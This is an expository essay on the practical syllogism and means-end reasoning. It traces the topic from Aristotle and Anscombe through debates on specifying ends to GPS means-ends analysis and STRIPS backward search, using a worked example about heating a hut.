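# Means-End Reasoning and the Practical Syllogism as a Model of Goal-Directed Agency

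## The practical syllogism and the parts of means-end reasoning

Means-end reasoning takes an agent from something it wants to bring about to something it can do now. For example, a cook who wants bread by noon might work back to lighting the oven at ten. The practical syllogism is the oldest scheme for setting out such reasoning. It has a few premises, one about what the agent wants and another about how to get it, and it results in an action. Aristotle devised it in the fourth century BC to explain how animals, including people, come to move. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took it up again in a short book in the 1950s to explain what it is to do something intentionally. Philosophers generally credit that book with reviving the subject of action, as McGinn notes in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention*.

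An invented case will fix the vocabulary. It adapts a hut that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used as his stock example, and that Anscombe discussed in replying to him. On 1 November the owner of an unheated hut wants it fit to live in by 1 December, and she has £700 to spend. The hut needs 4 kW of heat, or 2 kW with insulation. The wiring bears no heater above 2 kW. Two courses would do the job:

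| Means | Heat supplied | Heat the hut then needs | Cost | Time to get and fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 kW stove | 5 kW | 4 kW | £450 | 14 days |
| Insulation (£500) with a 2 kW heater (£60) | 2 kW | 2 kW | £560 | 9 days |

She can afford either course but not both, since together they cost £1,010. The heater alone would supply only half the heat the bare hut needs.

An end is what an agent is trying to achieve or do, and for the sake of which it does other things. In this example, the end is a hut fit to live in by 1 December. A means is something the agent does, or could do, to achieve an end. The same thing is often both a means and an end. Fitting the stove is a means to a habitable hut, but it is also the end that ordering the stove serves, and the habitable hut may in turn be a means to a quiet winter's work. A premise is a consideration the agent reasons from, whether at the start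 or along the way, such as that the stove takes 14 days. In a practical syllogism, the major premise concerns the end or a general rule, and the minor premise connects it with the means or with the case at hand.

An intention is a commitment to doing something, as distinct from merely wanting it. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, draws this contrast from Aristotle's remarks on wishing. A man can wish for immortality, or wish that a particular athlete would win, even if he can do nothing to bring it about. On Price's account, deliberation starts only when the wish has become a provisional intention. It is provisional because the goal may turn out to be unreachable, or reachable only with unacceptable sacrifice. The hut owner may have wanted a warm hut for years before she formed the intention and started pricing stoves on 1 November.

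### Aristotle's cloak

The main text is chapter 7 of Aristotle's *On the Motion of Animals*, which scholars usually cite as *De Motu Animalium*. In it, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to movement and sometimes does not. He answers that someone who puts two practical premises together immediately acts, so long as nothing prevents him, just as someone who puts the two premises of a proof together immediately grasps the conclusion.

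His fullest example is a man who ends up making a cloak. The man begins from a lack: he needs a covering. That need not lead anywhere yet. Price takes it to presuppose a desire to get what one needs, here presumably for warmth or health, and a man could have that desire and go on shivering. Next comes the thought that a cloak is a covering, which picks out one thing that would meet the need. The man infers that he needs a cloak. (A blanket would also cover him, so the inference is looser than it looks, and the conditions under which a means really follows from an end are a large subject in themselves.)

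The man then brings in a rule that he should make what he needs. This isn't true in general, since people also buy and borrow cloaks, and Price calls it either unreal or good only in a particular context. But Price also thinks the reasoning becomes practical with this rule. Having a cloak is now something for the man to bring about, rather than just something desirable. He concludes that he should make a cloak, and Aristotle adds that this conclusion is an action, a claim that commentators still dispute. The man then reasons that if there is to be a cloak, something else must come first, and something else before that. He works backward until he reaches a step he can take, and he takes it.

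Aristotle next sorts the premises of action into two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". Klaus Corcilius, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), interprets the first kind as a desire for some practical good and the second as the awareness of such a good within the agent's immediate reach. In the cloak example, the need for a covering is a premise of the good, and the thoughts about what would cover him and how to get it are premises of the possible. For the hut owner, the premise of the good is that the hut ought to be habitable by 1 December, and a premise of the possible is that she can have a big enough stove in place within 14 days for £450.

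Neither kind of premise is enough on its own to make someone act, since the first gives the owner only a wish and the second only knowledge about stoves. A "possible" means must be one she can carry out, as well as one that would work. Insulating the hut and fitting the stove would certainly keep it warm, but doing both costs £950 and she has £700. Corcilius points to a similar restriction in the preceding chapter, where Aristotle counts an object of desire as a mover only if the animal thinks it can achieve it by its own action.

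### Two patterns under one name

Aristotle's first example in the chapter works differently from most of the cloak example. A man thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and he walks immediately. The major premise is a rule, and the minor premise brings a case under it. Walking is what the rule requires of him, not a means to anything.

This example lacks the gap between end and action that means-end reasoning involves. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, holds that reasoning is practical only when what the agent wants lies some way beyond what he does now, so he has to work out how the action will secure it. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, reports that she refused to call "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" practical reasoning because it involves no calculation. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, draws the same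 distinction with two cases. A woman who goes skiing because it is healthy and fun acts for a reason, but she has not worked anything out. If her doctor has told her to lower her blood pressure by doing something relaxing, and she chooses skiing because she finds it relaxing, she has reasoned from an end to a means.

The two patterns can occur together. The man with the cloak applies a rule (make what you need) while looking for a means. Suppose the hut owner picks up a 3 kW heater in a shop. No heater above 2 kW may go on her wiring, and this one is above 2 kW, so she puts it back. She is applying a rule to a case, but she is in the shop only because she is looking for a means to a warm hut.

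The two kinds of reasoning are still worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. A rule-and-case syllogism fails when the rule is bad or the case does not fall under it. Someone reasoning from an end can have a good end and true beliefs and still choose a poor means, because another would have achieved the end with less effort or expense, or because this one ruins something else she cares about. Rules like the one about walking also leave no means to look for, whereas an end usually leaves several courses open, as the table for the hut does. Anscombe thought that modern philosophers had misunderstood the practical syllogism by taking it for a demonstration of what one ought to do. It is easy to make that mistake if one reads the walking example alone, and she insisted that practical syllogisms need not look like proofs.

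### The syllogism and deliberation

There is a long tradition of reading the practical syllogism as a picture of deliberation, the activity of working out what to do. Corcilius rejects that reading of Aristotle. He argues that the treatise is about how any animal, even an insect, sets itself in motion, and most animals do not deliberate. On his reading, Aristotle is drawing an analogy. A desire, together with the perception of something that would satisfy it, leads to movement in the way that two premises lead to a conclusion. The simplest example in the chapter fits this very well. An animal wants to drink, perceives something to drink, and drinks. Corcilius thinks that even the cloak example illustrates how desire and perception trigger movement, and that the man's means-end reasoning explains only how he comes to recognise the thing to go for.

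Price accepts the analogy for the lower animals but denies that it fully accounts for human action. His best evidence is Aristotle's remark that people do not stop to consider obvious premises. If walking is good for a man, the walker does not stop to consider that he is a man. Price argues that this distinction between premises that get attention and premises that do not makes no sense if there are no premises, only a desire and a perception that somewhat resemble them. He adds that the man in Aristotle's cloak example pursues a chain of means, which no thirsty animal does.

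But Price does not return to the traditional picture either. He describes deliberation as a search in which the agent weighs options, abandons some of them, and may come to doubt the end itself. The syllogism records the act finally chosen, the end it serves and the steps that connect the two. The hut owner might think first of the 2 kW heater, find that it supplies half the heat she needs, turn to insulation, and finally choose the stove because it is cheaper. The resulting syllogism includes a habitable hut, a stove and an order form, but not the heater, though she may have spent most of the afternoon considering it.

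Price's view seems more convincing for human agents, but Corcilius better explains why thirsty animals appear in the chapter at all. Neither takes the syllogism to be a transcript of somebody deliberating, and this shared point is more useful for understanding means-end reasoning than their disagreement.

### Anscombe's layout, and why "I want" is not a premise

Anscombe's own example is a farmer who wants a Jersey cow. It is natural to write out the farmer's reasoning in three lines. The first records the farmer's wish for a Jersey, the second notes that Hereford market sells good ones, and the third concludes that the farmer will go to Hereford. Anscombe thought this was wrong in its form, and that the first line had to come out. Small sets out what she puts in its place as an objective, a premise and an action, and the hut fits the same layout:

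| Part | The farmer | The hut owner |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (wanted) | To buy a Jersey cow | To have the hut fit to live in by 1 December |
| Premise (believed) | There are good Jersey cows at Hereford market | A 5 kW stove would heat the hut, and takes 14 days |
| Action (done) | Going to Hereford market | Ordering the stove |

The want still belongs to the reasoning, but it sets the purpose of the considerations instead of being one of them. The fact about Hereford gives the farmer a reason to go to market only in light of that objective. As Small observes, a farmer who wanted to ruin the farm might stay away from Hereford on the same grounds.

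Anscombe opposes the belief-desire view, which many philosophers hold and which is often called "Humean". In Alvarez's schema of this view, the premises are that I want to do X and that I believe doing Y is a means to doing X, and the conclusion is that I shall, or should, do Y. On this view, a man's reason for digging for treasure is that he wants to find it and believes that digging is the way to find it. Philosophers associate the view with Donald Davidson, though Alvarez leaves open whether Davidson held it about reasoning itself.

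Alvarez argues against treating an agent's desire as a premise of practical reasoning. She starts from the idea that the premises are the agent's reasons, and that a reason has to make the action look good to the agent in some respect. The fact that my house is too small for my books favours moving, but the mere fact that I want to move does not. The argument is persuasive in many cases, but it will not convince a philosopher who thinks that desires do give reasons, since that is the point in dispute.

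The other argument, which Small draws from the Jersey cow example, needs no theory of reasons. If "I want a Jersey cow" is added to the premises, it becomes one more fact, this time about the farmer's mind. What she should do about that fact depends on her objective. If she regards the craving as an expensive weakness, she should keep well away from Hereford. The premise was added only to settle what to do, and it can't do that without an objective. Adding the objective as a further premise would only raise the same question again.

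A want sometimes really is a premise, and these cases support Anscombe. Small mentions one that Anscombe discussed later, in which someone consults a psychiatrist because he wants to kill his parents. That want is one of the facts he reasons from, but his end is to be rid of the trouble. In Alvarez's milder version, someone visits the doctor because of a constant craving for chocolate. In both cases, the agent is not acting to satisfy the want that serves as a premise.

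Aristotle himself can seem to support the other side, because in the older English translation of his drinking example, appetite contributes the words "I want to drink". Price's version has "I should drink", and he follows John Cooper's suggestion that the line simply expresses thirst and is not a judgement. If that is right, the line belongs in Anscombe's top row.

A defender of the belief-desire view could answer that the view claims only that a desire and a belief together produce the action, not that the agent thinks about the desire. Anscombe has much less to object to in that claim. She too held that reasoning leads to action only if its starting point describes something wanted. Her argument is about the place of the want in the reasoning, and it leaves a good deal of room for theories about what causes people to act.

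### A process in the mind or an order in the action

One can read a layout like the farmer's in two ways. On the process reading, each line stands for something that happens in the agent. She has the objective, then the thought about Hereford, and these lead her to set off. On the order reading, the lines describe how some parts of what she does are for the sake of others, whether or not she ever had these thoughts.

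Anscombe's reason for choosing the order goes back to an earlier example in the book. A man is pumping water that he knows is poisoned into the supply of a house. If asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he answers that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the house's supply, and he is filling the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer gives the intention behind what the previous one described, and the last also gives an intention behind the arm movement. In Anscombe's view, he is doing one thing that has four descriptions, all of them intentional. An action can also have true descriptions under which it is not intentional. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, gives the simpler case of someone who intentionally throws a baseball and breaks a window without meaning to.

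In *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, Thompson (1998) points out that the man's answers run in the reverse order to reasoning from end to means. Reversing them gives a practical syllogism: to poison them, fill the supply; to fill it, pump; to pump, move the arm. McGinn quotes Anscombe's remark that Aristotle had described "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and that she had not noticed it was the same as hers until she had finished. This is why Anscombe could admit that such reasoning, set out in full, is absurd as an account of what people actually think, since nobody at a pump thinks about moving his arm.

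Frey (2023), who develops the order reading, holds that the agent's practical thought and reasoning typically make the parts of an action into parts of one whole, and that the syllogism displays this structure as a valid argument. She differs from the process reading in locating the reasoning in how the action is put together, and holds that it need not have happened beforehand.

Different evidence bears on the two readings. The process reading makes a psychological claim, so supporting it requires evidence that the thoughts occurred and affected the action. Such evidence includes what people report while they are still working something out, mistakes that trace back to a premise they skipped, and how long they take. Aristotle held that we act quickly when we act without reflection, and Price infers that action takes a little longer when both premises call for attention. One could test this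 by timing people. If they acted just as fast when the second premise was hard as when it was obvious, that would count against the process reading, at least as an account of those actions.

On the order reading, the first evidence of an agent's intention is how he answers "Why?", but his word is not always enough. Suppose the man at the pump says that he never cared about the poison and was only doing his job. The poisoning would then be a side effect, a foreseen result that is neither his end nor a means to it. Anscombe asks whether he can settle what his intentions are just by saying so, and she offers a sharper test. Someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot calmly accept that the second will not happen if he does the first. Suppose the man is now told that the pipe to the house has been cut. If he was pumping to poison the household, he has to dispute this, stop,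 or find a new purpose for pumping. If he calmly accepts it and keeps pumping as before, he was not pumping in order to poison anyone.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Suppose the hut owner has fitted stoves for twenty years and orders one within a minute of seeing frost on the window. She reports no reasoning and had no time for any. But when asked why she ordered it, she gives the whole chain up to 1 December, and when the supplier calls to say that nothing can arrive before Christmas, she cancels the order and asks about insulation. Someone else might recite every premise to himself before ordering the stove, yet keep the order after the same phone call because all he had really wanted was a stove.

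## Making a vague end definite

On 1 November the hut owner wants a hut fit to live in by 1 December. She can't look for means to that end yet, because "fit to live in" leaves open what would count as success. A sound roof, a bed, a lock on the door and a stove would all make the hut fitter to live in. Suppose she decides that the hut must hold 16 °C overnight. She can check that result with a thermometer, and the hut's heat loss becomes relevant. The figure of 4 kW already depends on a decision of this kind, because it is the power this hut needs to stay at 16 °C rather than a general requirement for being habitable.

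If she had taken "fit to live in" to mean furnished, she would have looked for a bed, a table and some shelves, and measured the doorway instead of checking the wiring. Either reading is a reasonable way to make the end definite, and she may want both. But each requires her to look for different things, and she can't start either search from the vague phrase alone.

Philosophers use the term "specification" for replacing a vague or generic end with a more definite one. It matters most for large aims. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear about what either requires. Until they make such an end more precise, they can't work out the means to it or rank the possible outcomes. So theories on which a rational agent picks the best-ranked option need specification as much as simple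 means-end reasoning does. Formal models of agents usually start with an end that someone has already stated exactly.

Organisations also have to make vague ends definite. Millgram (2012), in *Specificationism*, opens with Aramis, a guided transport system on which French public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. An engineer could not start building from one description he quotes, "the programmed metro seat", because it leaves open how many people share a car and whether the car stops along the way.

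### From generic to specific

Anscombe describes specification as movement along a scale, in a passage from her reply to von Wright that Small quotes. A man wants to be wealthy. When he has worked out something to do about it, he must have been aiming at some form of wealth, such as land, a regular income or a large sum of money. In the case of the hut, her scale starts at inhabitable, goes on to warm or furnished, and then to warmed with a coke stove. (She keeps it apart from the contrast between general and particular, since an end can concern one particular hut and still be vague.)

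An end can always be made more specific. Frying is a specific way of cooking, as Small notes, and deep-frying is more specific still. The owner therefore needs an end that is definite enough to act on, and how definite that is depends on her skills and circumstances. Small's example is a plan to walk across a field, which normally doesn't need to be more specific unless the field is mined.

Partway along Anscombe's scale, the descriptions begin to specify the means as well as the end. "Warm" describes the hut that the owner wants, while "warmed with a coke stove" also describes how she will get it. If she includes the stove in her end, she rules out insulation and a heater before comparing them with the stove. She would do better to specify only a temperature of 16 °C and choose the means after comparing the options.

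### What Aristotle says we deliberate about

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems to leave no room for reasoning of this kind, because he holds that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and ask how to reach it, and if several means would do, they ask which is easiest and best. Similarly, he says, we wish to be healthy but choose the acts that will make us healthy. He also warns that if we were always deliberating, we would go on forever.

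The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is broader than the English word. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, translates it literally as things toward, or pertaining to, the end. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two senses. The first is a cause that produces an already settled end, such as a cloak that covers a cold body or a drug that relieves pain. The second is a constituent of the end, something whose existence counts as realising the end in part or in full.

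Buying a stove is an instrumental means to a habitable hut. Being warm is a constitutive means, because it is part of what being habitable consists in. The owner can take an instrumental means without getting any closer to her end, as when she buys the stove but leaves it in its crate all winter. Achieving a constitutive means gives her part of the end itself, so if the hut is warm but the roof leaks, she still has part of what she wanted. The two also call for different inquiries. She can find out whether a stove will heat the hut by comparing its heat output with the hut's heat loss, but she can't determine by measurement how warm a habitable hut has to be.

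If Aristotle's phrase covers constituents, his denial rules out much less than it seems to. The owner can take habitability for granted and still deliberate about what it consists in. Cammack reports that most scholars, including Terence Irwin, Martha Nussbaum and Wiggins, now read him in roughly this way. They often add that an end fixed in one deliberation may have been the subject of an earlier one, since the doctor presumably once considered whether to become a doctor. They want partly to distinguish Aristotle's view from that of David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Irwin argues that if reason only finds means to ends set by desire, it has no influence on our ultimate ends.

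Wiggins also argues from Aristotle's remark that choice distinguishes good from bad character better than action does. The remark makes sense if people's choices reveal what they take a good life to be. It would be strange if choice were only a matter of picking effective techniques, since a bad person may excel at that.

### Cammack's restrictive reading

Cammack thinks Aristotle meant exactly what he wrote when he denied that we deliberate about ends. On the wider reading, deliberating about what contributes to an end includes deliberating about what counts as the end. She argues that this destroys the distinction the reading is supposed to explain, because it leaves nothing for "deliberating about the end" to refer to and makes it hard to see why Aristotle repeated his denial in several works. She also notes that when he investigates happiness he writes of searching, examining and defining,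 and she knows of no place where he writes of deliberating about it.

Cammack's main argument concerns what is in our power. For Aristotle, people deliberate about what they can bring about, and only when they have at least two options. Cammack argues that he uses the phrase "a person's end" only for the aim of all that person's actions, which is a flourishing life. People have that end by nature and do not choose it. An amusing evening or a new dress may be the end of a particular action, but from the person's point of view it is a means.

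Cammack's Aristotle assigns the grasp of ends to *nous*, a part of the intellect that he distinguishes from practical wisdom, so ends are not irrational on this reading. People can think well or badly about what flourishing is, but this thinking is philosophy. Wiggins also holds that ends require thought, but he assigns discovering and specifying them to practical wisdom.

The vocabulary is good evidence of how Aristotle used one verb. But he also says that people of practical wisdom deliberate well about what contributes to the good life in general, not just to health or strength. To do that, they would seem to need some view of what a good life contains. Cammack can answer that *nous* supplies this view and deliberation starts from it. The passage fits Wiggins's reading slightly better but does not rule out Cammack's.

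The dispute over Aristotle matters little for the hut, because on Cammack's reading a habitable hut is a means to flourishing, and the owner may deliberate about it freely. But another of her arguments does apply to the hut. Wiggins had said that someone who wants an amusing evening must first decide what would qualify as one. Cammack replies that words have their meanings for a whole linguistic community, so nothing counts as an amusing evening just *for me*. On her view, the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are competing means to an end that everyone already understands. By the same argument, 16 °C would be one possible means to a habitable hut, and the owner could have started her search without defining anything.

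Cammack is right about language, but the owner is not trying to change the meaning of "fit to live in". Her neighbour might be content with 12 °C, and both would be using the phrase correctly. Each is deciding how warm the hut must be before she stops looking for ways to heat it. One can call 16 °C a means, but only in Wiggins's second sense, since it does not make the hut habitable in the way that a stove makes it warm. Calling it a means also does not explain how the owner should choose it.

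### Three tests of a better specification

The title of Kolnai (1962), *Deliberation is of Ends*, contradicts Aristotle's remark, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Kolnai for the strong view that all genuinely practical reasoning is of ends. Cammack attributes a more modest final position to him. On her account, the ends that Kolnai thinks we deliberate about, such as buying a dress, serve further concerns, which he calls "themes" or "interests". This suggests that a good specification serves the concern behind it without doing too much damage to others. Kolnai's examples include relieving a headache and protecting one's stomach, which conflict if the headache pill upsets the stomach. The concern behind the hut is a quiet winter's work, so if the owner's fingers are too stiff to write at 10 °C, that counts in favour of 16 °C.

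Wiggins thinks that people usually start with a very vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. Their difficulty is to see what "really qualifies as an adequate and practically realisable specification" of it. A specification is adequate if meeting it would satisfy the want, and realisable if the person can meet it. The owner can't tell whether 16 °C is realisable until she has looked at stoves and prices, so she has to adopt it provisionally, search, and be ready to reconsider it.

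In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from deducing what a rule requires and from finding means to an end. He argues that the norms we start with need not hold strictly for every possible act, which leaves room to refine them. His test, from his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), is whether a specification gives the best fit among all of the agent's ends. A trained perception of the situation helps the agent notice which other ends are at stake.

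This test brings in matters unrelated to huts. Suppose the owner has promised to lend her brother £300. That leaves her £400, but the cheaper of her two courses costs £450. Her promise is now a reason to aim for a cooler hut, though it doesn't affect what makes a hut comfortable. Richardson does not offer a procedure for finding the best fit. *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver's review of the book of the same title, quotes Richardson's remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own".

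### Disguised means-end reasoning, or unguided choice

Critics can press the same dilemma on all three philosophers. The owner settles on 16 °C rather than 10 °C. If she chose it because she works better in the warm, 16 °C is a means to working well, and she is doing ordinary means-end reasoning. If she had no such reason, she simply picked a number. Richardson anticipates the second half of the dilemma. He concedes that concluding we can deliberate about ends may look like "a purely verbal victory" until someone shows that such deliberation can be rational.

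The philosopher Candace Vogler's "calculative view" supports the first half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it as the view that whenever, or almost whenever, someone has a reason to do something, this is partly because doing it is a step towards completing an action or a part of the whole action. A cook making a salad has a reason to chop nuts, but no reason to keep chopping once the salad is finished. Since parts count as well as steps, Vogler's view could also include constitutive means, such as keeping the hut warm as part of making it habitable.

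A defender of specification can accept this without giving up much of their position. The salad is an easy case because the cook already knows what goes into it. Someone who wants "something nice for supper" has to decide what the supper will be before anything can count as part of it. The owner wants warmth for the sake of her work, the work for the sake of a good winter, and perhaps a good winter for the sake of a good life. Each end is vaguer than the one before, and the last has no further end to which specifying it could be a means. So even if 16 °C is a means in the ordinary sense, specifying the final end cannot be means-end reasoning.

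The charge of unguided choice is harder to answer, and Anscombe gives good support for it. In *Intention* she considers someone who sees that a course of action would have a certain result and only then decides that he wants that result. If he wants it for no further end, she denies that he is reasoning with a view to an end. Small applies this to someone who picks the more pleasant of two ways of doing something. That person need not have been aiming all along, even vaguely, at doing it as pleasantly as possible. Similarly, the hut owner might see a stove with a glass door in a shop, like it, and start wanting a hut with a visible fire. Her end is now more specific, but she did not reach it by reasoning from "fit to live in".

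Some specification, then, is not reasoning. Wallace and Kiesewetter admit that reflection on our ends has no straightforward criteria of success and that it is often unclear when it is finished. They ask how people could clarify their most important ends if not by reasoning about them. This argument is weak, since people might just drift into clearer ends. A better reply is that people can discover that they have specified an end badly. If the owner settles on "furnished" and then sits shivering at her new table, she learns, by a standard she already held, that she left out something she wanted. Wiggins's account of Aristotle helps explain this. He writes that we wish for a good thing because we think it good, not the reverse. A specification can therefore miss what first seemed good about the thing.

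This standard does not settle the choice between 16 °C and 17 °C, but it excludes 5 °C, so the choice is not blind. Small quotes Sebastian Rödl, who thinks that practical reasoning moves from something general to a specification, and that there may naturally be more than one way to do this. In his view, anyone who counts that as a failure is refusing to consider what practical reasoning is.

Richardson's test has its own difficulty, because it requires all of one's ends to fit together. Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* casts doubt on whether anyone can carry it out. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements to one another until they agree. Millgram argues that it is available only locally, and that pressure towards it cannot be relied on to change theories throughout philosophy, still less outside it. He is discussing a method rather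 than a problem like the owner's, but the worry also applies here, because few people could list all of their ends, let alone adjust each to the rest.

*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt dissertation, raises the related problem that, over time, even a minor change in circumstances can radically alter which set of goals is most coherent. An owner who respecified her end every time the price of coal changed might never order anything.

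Both problems have partial remedies. The owner can check 16 °C against the few ends it plainly affects, such as her savings, her health and her work. This gives up some of what Richardson wanted, because she may overlook a conflict with an end she did not think of. For the problem about time, the dissertation recommends staying flexible early in planning and becoming less willing to change the plan later. In November she can reconsider 16 °C without losing anything, but once the stove is in place she should need a much better reason to do so.

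### Two ways to specify an end badly

We can work out the effect of a bad specification from the hut's figures. Suppose the temperature outside falls to 0 °C at night and the bare hut needs 4 kW to hold 16 °C. A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside, so the hut needs about 0.25 kW for each degree of difference.

Suppose first that the owner specifies "fit to live in" as "has a working heater". The 2 kW heater meets this for £60, leaving her £640, but it keeps the hut at only about 8 °C. She has found a cheap and reliable means to the end as she specified it, so nothing seems wrong until she spends a night there. She can catch the mistake by applying Wiggins's demand for adequacy, since a hut at 8 °C is not what she wanted. She can catch it with a test of fit only if she remembers to include her winter's work. Otherwise the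 heater looks like an excellent choice, because it fits her wish to save money so well.

Suppose she insists on 21 °C day and night. The bare hut would need 5.25 kW, slightly more than the stove supplies. The insulated hut would need about 2.6 kW, more than her wiring can carry. Only the stove and the insulation together would keep the hut that warm, and she can't afford both. If she treats this specification as the end itself, she will conclude that she can't live in the hut this winter.

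That conclusion does not follow, because she has shown only that she can't live there at 21 °C. She should go back up Anscombe's scale to "warm" and ask whether a lower temperature would still let her work. If 16 °C would, she can carry on searching. If an illness meant that she needed 21 °C, the specification was correct and she has to give up the end.

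## Searching back from the end to a first step

The hut owner now has an end she can check: by 1 December the hut must hold 16 °C overnight. She can't do that directly, the way she can pick up a telephone, so she has to find something she can do now that will lead to it. Aristotle describes this search in book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that people assume the end and consider what would produce it. If only one means would do, they ask what would produce that, and continue until they reach "the first cause, which in the order of discovery is last".

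The hut would stay at 16 °C if a big enough stove were burning in it. A stove could burn there if someone had fitted it, and someone could fit it if the supplier had delivered it. The supplier will deliver it if she orders it. She can order it, so she stops looking for earlier steps.

The "first cause" here is the action that starts everything else. The translation *Choice is deliberate desire of things in our power* glosses the phrase as "ultimate goal". That can't be right, because the owner knew her goal from the start and discovered the order form last. Aristotle says people stop inquiring how to act once they have traced the moving principle back to themselves.

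### The comparison with geometry

Aristotle compares deliberation with the way a geometer analyses a construction. To draw an equilateral triangle on a line AB, for example, the geometer begins by supposing that the triangle is already there, with its third corner at C. Then C is as far from A as B is, so it lies on the circle around A that passes through B. For the same reason, it lies on the circle around B that passes through A. Anyone with a pair of compasses can draw those circles, so the analysis stops. To make the drawing, the geometer starts with the circles, marks a point where they cross, and joins it to A and B.

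People act in the reverse of the sequence in which they plan, because each step they think of depends on the next. The owner thinks of a burning stove, then a fitted one, then a delivered one, then an order. She has to place the order first, since nothing else can happen without it.

The comparison is loose in one respect. The geometer works out where C has to be, whereas the owner picks one of several ways to warm a hut, and insulation with a small heater would have done as well. This difference affects how we apply Aristotle's advice to give up the search if we come upon an impossibility, such as needing money we can't get. If the stove cost £750, the owner would have to give up on the stove, but not yet on warming the hut. She should go back to the last point at which she had another option, and give up the end only when she has no options left.

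What counts as possible also depends on other people. Aristotle includes what our friends can do for us, because their action starts with us. If the owner can rely on her brother to fit the stove, she needn't work out how to fit it herself.

Some searches are much shorter than others. Aristotle says that we deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because people have worked out navigation less exactly, and that we don't deliberate at all about how to write the letters of the alphabet. Psychologists similarly hypothesize that expertise allows people to substitute recognition for search (VanLehn, 1988, *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*). That would explain how an owner who had fitted stoves for twenty years could order one at the first sight of frost.

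### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a computer program that searches in much the way Aristotle described. They had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. But according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems suggested a more goal-directed strategy than that program used. People chose each step by how well it would help them get from their current position to their goal. Newell and his colleagues built GPS around this strategy, called means-ends analysis.

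GPS works with states, which describe how things stand, and operators, which change one state into another. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can use it, and effects. As the teaching page *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains, the program also has a table that connects each kind of difference between states with operators that may reduce it. VanLehn gives the method in four steps, which come to this:

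1. Compare the current state with the desired one. If they don't differ, stop, because the problem is solved.
2. Look for operators that would reduce the difference and choose one. If there are none, report failure.
3. Compare the current state with the operator's preconditions. If some do not hold, make them the new goal and return to step 2. Otherwise, apply the operator.
4. Judge whether the new state seems likely to lead to the desired one. If so, return to step 1, and if not, report failure.

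Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and taking a flight would reduce it most. The traveller can't fly yet because she isn't at the airport and has no ticket. GPS ignores this when it selects the operator, then treats each missing precondition as a separate problem and applies the same method to it. Getting to the airport becomes a subgoal, and finding a taxi may become a subgoal of that.

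Step 3 can go wrong if the subgoals get no easier. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of GPS working on a logic problem, in which the program drops one subgoal with the comment "No easier than Goal 6", referring to an earlier goal in the same search. Without some check of this kind, a program could keep setting subgoals forever, just as Aristotle feared that deliberation could go on endlessly.

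People working on logic problems would also briefly ignore the details, sketch a short plan, and then go back to fill it in, which the first version of GPS could not do. The traveller might similarly settle on driving and flying before she thinks about tickets. Newell and Simon extended the program to solve a simplified version of the problem first and use that solution as a guide to the full one. Laird and Rosenbloom add that the extended program still lacked the flexibility of the human subjects, who switched back and forth between sketch and detail.

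### Backward search over STRIPS operators

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gave operators the form that most later work on automated planning builds on. The paper describes a still unfinished program for a robot that moved around and pushed objects. Each operator has a list of preconditions, an "add list" of statements that become true when the robot uses it, and a "delete list" of statements that may no longer be true.

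These lists deal with the frame problem. In an earlier system, which treated planning entirely as theorem proving, the programmer had to write axioms for everything an action left unchanged. After the robot crossed the room, the system might have to prove that a box in the corner was still there. In STRIPS, anything not on an operator's lists stays as it was.

The owner's options look like this as STRIPS operators, with her money treated as a running total:

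| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light the stove | Stove fitted | Hut at 16 °C | |
| Fit the stove | Stove delivered | Stove fitted | |
| Order the stove | £450 in hand | Stove delivered | £450 |
| Run the 2 kW heater | Heater delivered, insulation fitted | Hut at 16 °C | |
| Fit the insulation | Insulation delivered | Insulation fitted | |
| Order the insulation | £500 in hand | Insulation delivered | £500 |
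| Order the heater | £60 in hand | Heater delivered | £60 |

Backward search starts from a set of conditions, G, that have to be true at the end. An operator is relevant if it adds at least one condition in G and deletes none of the others. Working back through it replaces G with a new set:

G′ = (G without the conditions the operator adds) together with the operator's preconditions.

The search repeats this until everything in the set is already true. For the stove, it goes as follows:

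| Conditions still to be met | Operator chosen |
|---|---|
| Hut at 16 °C | Light the stove |
| Stove fitted | Fit the stove |
| Stove delivered | Order the stove |
| £450 in hand | None, since she has £700 |

Reading the right-hand column upwards gives the plan: order the stove, fit it, light it.

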